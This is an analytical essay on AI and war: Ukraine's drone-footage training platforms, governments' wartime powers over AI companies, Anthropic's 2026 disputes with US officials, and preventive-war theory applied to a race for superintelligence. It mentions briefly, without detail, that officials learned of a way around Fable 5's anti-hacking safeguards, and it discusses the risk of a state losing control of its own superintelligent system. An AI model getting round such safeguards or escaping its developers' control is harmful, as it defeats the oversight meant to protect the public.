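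The collection, now called Avengers AI Labs, holds more than 5 million labelled frames, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Each frame is a single image, though some outlets describe them as videos. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would make less than two days of video. Ukraine has also opened 2 million hours of raw drone footage to its allies and adds five terabytes a day, according to Fakti.bg. The raw footage would take 228 years to watch, so labelled data is much scarcer than footage.

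Brave1 is a government body that connects start-ups with front-line units and public money. In January 2026 it opened a second training platform, the Dataroom, built with Palantir and focused first on finding and intercepting enemy drones, according to the ministry's announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026), more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June, but the published documents don't explain who owns the resulting data or what Palantir gets in return.

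Palantir has worked with Ukraine since Karp visited Kyiv in June 2022. Its software combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports so that commanders can plan operations in one program, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, runs a company that makes AI-guided drones for Ukraine. Fedorov said in May that partners train their models on data from a real war and that Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner in return.

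Foreign companies have also learned from failures in Ukraine. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine a drone that Russian jamming defeated because it could use only fixed radio frequencies. Skydio staff made more than 30 visits between 2022 and 2024 and helped shape a replacement that resists jamming and navigates without satellites. Dependence on foreign suppliers also has risks. In November, speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service from Elon Musk's SpaceX, disrupted Ukrainian crews who hunt Shaheds. Kryzhanivska cites a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed.

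### How the lessons reach other armies

Ukraine shares its drone footage with allies by agreement. Germany signed the first deal in April 2026, and in September Britain became the first foreign state with access to Avengers AI Labs itself. Up to a dozen British companies will develop systems that work when communications or satellite navigation fail. The companies must work inside a closed computing environment and cannot download the images, which Ukraine releases after a delay to protect its soldiers. Access is free, but they have to license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army. An American firm, Enabled Intelligence, plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (Hale, 2026).

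The Gulf states had a more urgent reason to learn from Ukraine, because Iran attacked them with Shahed drones this year. Zelensky sent specialists to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, and his government began negotiating sales of interceptor drones.

Russia also collects combat data for AI, but outsiders don't know whether it shares that data with Iran, China or North Korea, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ* (2026). Hardware clearly moves between these countries. Russia's newest jet-powered attack drone, the Geran-5, has a Chinese engine and resembles an Iranian drone, the Karrar. Its flight computer is based on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and it contains German and American parts too. China has meanwhile banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. Chinese suppliers could learn from Russian customers how their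 parts perform in combat, and the North Korean troops who went to Russia have probably brought home some experience of drone warfare. Neither would give an army the labelled images needed to train a model. But Iran, China and North Korea can also learn a good deal from what Ukrainian companies and foreign journalists publish.

### Whether the war has advanced frontier AI

Battlefield AI and frontier AI have been moving in different technical directions. Avengers found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, analysed drone video much more accurately than a single large one. Small models also suit single-use drones, because they run on cheap chips and engineers can update them quickly. A better tank detector does little to help frontier laboratories, which build very large general models.

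Most of the technical knowledge used at the front has come from civilian AI. Ukrainian engineers build on open-source image-recognition software. Skydio first developed its tracking system to film athletes, and the start-up that helped Zvook recognise aircraft by sound had made artificial voices for Hollywood.

Ukraine spends too little on computers for its drones to change what chipmakers build. Its drone budget for 2026 is €30 billion (roughly $35 billion), about a sixth of what Amazon alone has committed to infrastructure this year, and most of it pays for things like motors, batteries and explosives. Even if every one of the 9 million drones carried a $300 computer, which is far from the case, the computers would cost $2.7 billion, or about 6 per cent of TSMC's revenue in a single quarter.

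The Ukrainian footage is unique and matters a great deal to companies that make military software, but it is much less useful for teaching a model to write code or do research. A laboratory that wanted it for general training would also face the ban on downloads, at least at Avengers AI Labs. Long recordings of the physical world might one day help train robots, but the companies now using the footage are building weapons and tools for analysts.

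The war has drawn engineers out of consumer technology, including Azhnyuk, who used to make pet cameras. They have become experts in drones, cameras and cheap electronics. If this has affected frontier AI at all, it has probably taken a few people away from the field.

The best case for a link is that frontier laboratories have taken on defence work during the war. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and that December it announced a partnership with the American weapons company Anduril to defend against drones. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The war had made drone defence urgent, so it probably influenced the Anduril deal. But competition with China gave Washington a reason to want these companies' help even without the war. The contracts were also small for companies of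 this size. The $200 million ceiling is less than 1 per cent of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in one round in February 2026.

The war may matter more for what it has led governments to believe. The head of Brave1 told Fakti.bg that AI could become the equivalent of nuclear weapons, and British ministers presented access to Ukraine's data as a way to strengthen Britain's defences. So far, governments that share this view have mostly bought drones and access to data. They would affect frontier AI much more if they concluded that the largest models also decide wars, and began to direct the companies that build those models.

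## What governments at war can do with AI companies

On 24 February 2026, four days before the first strikes on Iran, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the AI company Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use of its models. In June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The United States was not fighting a great power at either time. A government at war with a great power would have more reason to direct AI companies, and could try to speed up their work as well as restrict it.

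A government at war could pay for research and data centres, give laboratories first claim on chips and electricity, make rival companies share their work, or merge them into a single national project. Any of these measures would probably also bring securitisation, and the secrecy and state control that come with it can slow research.

### Legal powers in the United States and China

The main American law for directing industry in wartime is the Defense Production Act of 1950, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. The president can also offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production, and approve voluntary agreements between companies. Such agreements could let rival laboratories coordinate in ways that might otherwise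 break antitrust law, according to The Conference Board, a business research group.

The president can put government orders first only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A blockade of Taiwan would make it easy to argue that AI processors meet this test. The Pentagon could then move ahead of other customers at Nvidia or a cloud company, and a laboratory working on a defence contract could probably claim priority from its own suppliers.

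The Defense Production Act does not let the president take over a laboratory. It originally included powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, and settle labour disputes, but Congress let these lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. A president who wanted to nationalise an AI company would therefore probably need a new law, though Congress might pass one quickly in a major war.

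Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and the latest extension, in a stopgap law, runs only to 11 December 2026, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew them until 2031 but let the president put government orders first only in a declared emergency or disaster. That limit would matter little in a war with China, because the president would almost certainly declare an emergency.

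China's government has wider powers. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets it requisition civilian property, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot could not expect a judge to protect them from a wartime order.

### What wartime research achieved in the 1940s

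Before 1940 the American government paid for very little research outside agriculture. During the Second World War its Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in recent prices. The work included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early research on atomic fission. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) found from the agency's records that at the height of the war the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war.

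Gross and Sampat then followed patenting in each county and field of technology until 1970. Before the war, patenting grew at the same pace in places that would receive heavy OSRD funding as it did elsewhere. By 1970 the heavily funded places produced 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than places that received no OSRD money. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, patenting in electronics rose nearly 30-fold during the war and fell almost to its old level afterwards, but by 1960 it was ten times the pre-war figure.

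According to Gross and Sampat, later federal funding helped this growth but does not explain it, and neither do patents by the original contractors. They think wartime research drew a critical mass of engineers and companies to certain places, and that others moved there or started new firms. Because one county's gains could have come at another's expense, they also compared the United States with other countries. By 1970, American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting. The comparison allows for differences between countries that affected every technology, but it would still overstate OSRD's effect if the war had particularly damaged, say, European electronics.

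OSRD also left most researchers at their companies and universities, which mobilisation in the First World War had disrupted by drawing scientists out of their laboratories. A government that wanted faster AI would do better to copy OSRD's contracts than to bring engineers into the military.

The atomic bomb is the usual model for a national AI project. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Much of this went to factories that made bomb fuel by different methods, which the Army built before anyone knew which methods would work. No company would have made an atomic bomb on its own, so nearly all of this was money that private industry would not have spent.

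Mobilisation also held back technologies that the armed forces did not need. Commercial television began in the United States in 1941, but in 1942 the government stopped factories from making sets for the public. Production did not resume until the war ended. AI companies sell mainly to civilians, and a government short of chips might similarly restrict some of their services.

### Pressure on Anthropic in 2026

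Hegseth's deadline came after months of negotiation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon now wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it thought Claude too unreliable, and on mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought existing law did not properly cover. Hegseth threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. These threats were inconsistent, since the first would have required him to call Anthropic essential to national security and the second to call it a danger.

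Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Six months later the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a second law, which defines such risks more broadly, and an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic is challenging the ruling, but for now the Pentagon can make its contractors remove Claude from their work for it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*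 (2026).

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. If one laboratory were far ahead of the rest during a war, officials would have more reason to compel it than to blacklist it. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the dispute did not settle whether the government can use the Act to force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions.

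The June order came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those in the United States or on its own staff. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards against using Fable 5 for hacking.

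Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. It had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique it had seen revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

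The Commerce Department often sends private letters like the Anthropic order, usually to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had advised since 2009 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. According to S&P Global (2026), no other agency reviewed the order, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that none had to.

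On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Meanwhile, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request, DW reported.

An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary system for reviewing new models, and Just Security argues that a compulsory one would need authority from Congress. But a company has little freedom to refuse once officials have shown they can take its best product off the market in an evening. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and is vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that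 did not cooperate. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finished the review rules in early August but kept them secret. They were still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

A president at war would therefore already have a quick, though legally doubtful, way to control the release of new models. Judges might also defer to the government more than the California judge did, since she found no evidence that officials really feared sabotage by Anthropic.

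### How mobilisation could slow AI

Losing staff can stop a laboratory from training its next model, while restrictions on releasing a model do not. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models for two weeks. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, the same reasoning could require a licence for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems at any company. In a war with China, officials would probably scrutinise Chinese citizens first, and a laboratory could lose researchers it could not quickly replace.

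In December 1942, when Italy and the United States were at war, Enrico Fermi's Manhattan Project team started the first nuclear reactor. Fermi was still an Italian citizen, but officials accepted the security risk because they needed him. Governments today might do the same for the best AI researchers, but they probably could not quickly vet hundreds of less famous engineers.

Secrecy slows research by keeping people from building on each other's work. During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 inventions secret, and other engineers could not learn from them until the orders ended. Wartime secrecy would slow AI research less now than it would have a decade ago, because the leading laboratories already publish little about how they train their best models. It might slow research more if security rules stopped teams within the same laboratory from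 seeing each other's code and results.

The armed forces could also take chips from research. The programs that steer drones in Ukraine need very little computing power, but using the largest models to analyse intelligence, plan operations and hack would need much more. If the military took a fifth of a laboratory's processors, the laboratory would lose about three months of progress at the normal rate of compute growth. If a blockade of Taiwan had cut new supply by 90 per cent, the laboratory would need more than a year to replace those processors from new deliveries.

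The effect of state control on private investment is harder to predict. The political risk firm Stratfor argued in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. A company also has less money for chips if officials can stop its sales overnight. But Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the Pentagon dispute, even as government contractors became more cautious, and TSMC raised its investment plans in the months after the June order. A chip cutoff or a stock market crash would probably hurt investment far more than government orders would.

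### How much mobilisation would add

OSRD and the Manhattan Project sped up research that had little other funding, whereas AI already has large private investment. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, about 24 times what OSRD spent in the whole war. At that rate, it would spend the Manhattan Project's total cost every two months. Share of national output is a fairer comparison, because the economy has grown. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year. The same share would be roughly $125 billion now, still well below Amazon's figure.

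The Defense Production Act would add little money for AI companies at its present scale. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion under it for the 2027 budget year, a seventh of Amazon's spending, and much of that would go to chemicals, minerals and munitions. Congress could provide far more in a war, but a laboratory that cannot buy enough processors could do little with extra money except outbid other buyers for the few that remain.

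Government money would matter much more if private money disappeared. In a war over Taiwan, investors might abandon AI companies just as chips became scarce and expensive. The US government could keep the companies running, and it could guarantee chip purchases so that chipmakers kept building factories in Arizona. One per cent of American output is a little over $300 billion a year, and governments have spent far larger shares of output on major wars.

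Mobilisation could probably have its largest effect by concentrating existing chips. Suppose one laboratory has a tenth of American AI compute and the government raises its share to half. If a two-year blockade cut new supply by 90 per cent, the laboratory would end the war with about 7.6 times its original compute, compared with 6.25 times after two years of peace at the industry's usual growth rate. One project could escape the delay that everyone else suffered. But the fastest-growing laboratories add compute more quickly than the industry as a whole, and one growing threefold a year would have had nine times its original compute after two years of peace.

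Concentration would also change the balance between the two countries. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but it is divided among many companies and uses. If China gave half of its compute to one project while the largest American laboratory had a tenth of American compute, the laboratory would have only 1.4 times as much as the Chinese project. American officials who expected this might pool American chips in response.

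Combining AI companies into a single project would be difficult in practice. Google's and Nvidia's chips are hard to use together for one training run because they need different software and sit in data centres far apart. Researchers from rival companies would have to agree on one design and might quit rather than work under military rules. Competing companies can also try different approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did to make bomb fuel, and a single AI project might lose that advantage.

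In 2024, with no great-power war under way, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) objects that a secret race would give its leaders extreme power at home without public debate, and that rival states might attack the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI, sees some advantages in central control, since a single project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading. The agenda still judges the plan unacceptably dangerous, and it lists as an open question how to bring existing companies into a national project.

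How much a national project could achieve may depend on when it starts. Leaders who took advanced AI seriously only once a war had begun would have to merge companies, vet staff and move computing work between data centres during the fighting. The Manhattan Project took almost three years even with nearly unlimited priority, so a project that began during a one-year blockade would probably finish too late to affect the war. It could still determine which country led in AI afterwards.

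## How the AI race could itself start a war

A government that pooled its chips and researchers in one national AI project would worry its rivals long before the project finished. If they expected its success to leave them at that government's mercy, they might decide to fight while they still had a chance. Political scientists studied this kind of war, called preventive war, for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI.

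### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

Wars kill people and destroy property, so even the winner would usually have been better off getting the same gains by agreement. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each side 10 worth of damage. Each expects 40 from a war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division.

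Fearon gives two main reasons why states fight instead of making a deal. One is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave an immediate attack an even chance of success. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a boast and revealing the war plan would have spoiled it. The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a side that grows stronger cannot bind itself to keep a deal, since no court or police force stands above states to enforce their promises.

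In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that hidden information is a poor explanation for some wars. Britain, for example, became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, even though better information should have made a deal easier to find. Powell shows that several kinds of commitment problem have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

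Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year for two years. One state is in decline and would win a war with probability 0.6 this year but only 0.1 next year. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and war destroys 5 per cent of its value.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 1.14. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rival will have no reason to leave it more than it could win by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The rival could promise more, but both sides know that it would have no reason to keep the promise. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.095, and the declining state fights. If p1 and p2 are its chances of winning this year and next, and d is the share of the prize that war destroys, it fights now when

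2 × p1 × (1 − d) > 1 + p2 × (1 − d)

If war destroyed 20 per cent of the prize, fighting would be worth 0.96 and peace 1.08, so the state would accept its decline. It would fight only if war destroyed less than about 9 per cent. The table adds two variations.

| Share war destroys | Chance of winning later | Years at stake | Value of war now | Value of peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.10 | Fights |
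| 20% | 0.1 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.08 | Waits |
| 5% | 0.3 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.29 | Waits |
| 20% | 0.1 | 3 | 1.44 | 1.16 | Fights |

*Values to the declining state, which would win a war now with probability 0.6.*

With a third year at stake, the declining state fights even when war destroys a fifth of the prize, because its rival will make concessions only while still weak, but the decline is permanent. Powell works out the case of states that care about the distant future almost as much as the present. In his version the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war, which makes war less attractive than in the table. A fall in its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.1 would still lead to war unless the fighting destroyed more than a third of the prize.

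In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, rather than a later attack. In 1914 German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this worry caused the First World War on its own, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war. A rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving up part of its new strength. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains.

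### How a lead in AI could create the same danger

Some writers think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would reduce other states' prospects more sharply than any army could. If the first state to own it could disarm everyone else, its rivals' chances in a later war would drop close to zero, perhaps within months. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, stresses the speed of this change in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The Cold War powers had years to work out ideas of deterrence and build contacts between their armed forces, but AI could change the strategic position in weeks.

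AI also makes it easier for governments to misjudge each other, as Russia and Japan did in 1904. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI models are often inaccurate. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

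*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence assumes both that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia also have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. They could learn about the danger without spies, since in 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

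Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and America would have less reason to. America might hide its project, but a project that large would be visible in its electricity use, purchases and staff movements. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Protecting the finished model from Chinese spies would also give China more reason to use force, while failing to protect it would mean America gained little from the race.

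An enemy might limit its attack to hacking data centres or hitting them with conventional missiles, hoping that Washington would not start a nuclear war in reply. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Because the players risked nothing real, the game is better evidence of how such a war might begin than of how likely it is.

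They still think two informed governments could avoid a race, and they explain why with a simple game. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

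The result depends on how much a state would gain by winning alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A 2025 RAND model treats the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman put the gain from winning low because they think the winner could easily lose control of its own system, or lose its democracy to the few people who ran the system. A government that dismissed both dangers would see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

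Rendall and colleagues see three risks for a state in an AI race. It might end up at war, lose the race, or win it and lose control of what it had built. Fear of losing makes loss of control more likely, because it pushes each side to spend less time and money on safety. Katzke and Futerman show how a government could knowingly accept this risk. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance that they would lose control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they stopped, China would build one and either dominate them or lose control of it. If they care only about national survival, they will go ahead.

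Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would reduce this risk, because the leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would let America reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. They say he also assumes that an American government would use the lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

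They also doubt that the race has begun. They do not see China trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence before the United States. The United States has sold China some advanced chips, which would be strange in an all-out race. They think much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in it. In a trust dilemma such talk does harm, because a government that believes its rival is racing has reason to race too.

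### Why a war over AI may still be unlikely

A rival's lead in AI threatens a state's survival only if it defeats nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country that size could not have resisted a determined great power without an ally. Now a few warheads that could survive an attack make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the dispute can outbid the stronger one.

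To cancel this effect, AI would have to help its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly every warhead. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would need to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores simultaneously, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a superintelligent system could not calculate the attack's chance of success with any confidence. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose its moves at random. It could keep submarines in inland lakes such as Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine ships. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle bombs in by other routes. Russia has already built a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

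In the example's terms, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI keeps strong bargaining power over the issues it cares about most, so its later prospects do not collapse. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival could also destroy far more than a third of what is at stake.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But this uncertainty weakens both sides of the argument. If nobody can say what superintelligence would do, the leader of a state that is behind cannot be confident that it must attack now, and everyone understands the losses an attack would bring. Fearon's argument is stronger for AI systems that still depend on sensors, missiles and factories than for a superintelligence that nobody can yet describe. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who discussed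 the question on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, think that whether nuclear deterrence survives will determine how much is at stake in the AI competition.

Fearon concedes that improvements in AI could do harm even if deterrence survives. A state that worried about its nuclear forces might build more of them and put them on higher alert, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. In Powell's model of this problem, a state that keeps negotiating gives its enemy the chance to attack first. If war destroys 5 per cent of the prize, patient states cannot keep the peace once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than about 5 percentage points. If war destroys 20 per cent, the threshold is 25 points. Nuclear war would destroy so much that the danger lies mainly in limited attacks, such as hacking the other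 side's command systems.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three ways in which AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the overall probability low, but found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits the bargaining theory, since a state that already has AGI would attack from a position of strength. The danger would therefore continue after someone had won the race. An American lead could tempt Washington to strike. At least one American analyst has also urged the government to consider attacking Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first.

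Leaders would also have to believe the forecasts. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, which lowers the risk of preventive war but raises the risk that they neglect safety. RAND published a later version of the working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI concluded from it that an attack becomes more likely the more firmly leaders believe in powerful AI, so experts who warn governments about AI may add to the danger.

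Leaders take AI more seriously now than they did in 2025. Trump said in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But he could think AI is vital to the economy without believing that it will let the United States disarm China. His government's approval of chip sales to China suggests that he does not expect a decisive military contest soon. A rapid, public jump in AI capabilities could change that expectation much faster than governments could agree on rules.

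### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed deterring bids for AI dominance through what they called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made such a bid, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and covert damage and, if that failed, by attacking data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try.

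*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds the threat to attack a rival's AI sites not credible. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that spies could not track a rival's progress well enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres do little to answer these objections, because they hit only a few sites close to Iran.

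Hacking would be less dangerous than bombing, but it might only slow a project down. The victim might also not notice the sabotage or mistake it for an accident, in which case it would not deter anyone. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it cannot compete in AI. A plan that considers only two rivals could therefore fail because of a third country.

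Research on older kinds of weapon suggests when such threats work. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that most power shifts large and fast enough to create a serious danger of war come from deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme. The threat of attack usually prevents investment that rivals can see. When rivals cannot tell whether a country is investing, they may attack one that is not, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

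Satellites can detect data centres, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or serving customers. Brundage thinks governments could reduce this uncertainty by accounting for how most computing power is used, perhaps with special hardware that confirms it. He also distinguishes threatening force to uphold agreed safety standards from a sudden strike by a frightened rival. Agreed standards would set a threshold for using force, which mutual sabotage lacks.

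### Promising not to use a lead

The United States could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use superior AI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this strategy restraint and recommends it only as one option to compare with others. It argues from American self-interest, since a war with China would do the United States great harm even in victory. Chinese leaders might fear an American lead even if private companies held it. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as a sign of American state power.

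Any such promise faces the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest divide into two parts. First, powerful AI could make the gains from breaking a promise so large that no penalty set today would outweigh them. Second, a government's aims can change, either because new people take office or because the same people want more once they have more power. For example, a Chinese leader who believed the current American president might still worry about the next one.

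Speeches alone would therefore achieve little. Patell and Guest consider measures that would attach serious consequences to breaking a promise, and others that would make some uses of AI impossible. These include limits on presidential war powers, rules inside government on who may use the most capable systems, and written instructions for AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, however, a foreign government would have little reason to trust limits that a company had written into its model.

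But even a partly convincing promise can prevent a war. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders see a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage from AI is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy their state. Multiplied together, these give a 10 per cent risk that their state will be destroyed this way. If American measures cut the last figure to 25 per cent, the risk would fall to 5 per cent, and a war to prevent it would be much harder to justify.

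A state could also reduce its own fear of falling behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to damage and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons, whoever leads the race. In terms of the example, these measures raise a state's chance of winning later, so it has less reason to fight now. They also don't require rivals to trust each other, which makes them easier to start than a treaty.

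### Whether Taiwan's chips protect the island or make it a target

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. The silicon shield, the protection Taiwan is supposed to get from its chips, would make that less likely. The shield could work by making a war more damaging to China, or by giving the United States a stronger reason to defend the island.

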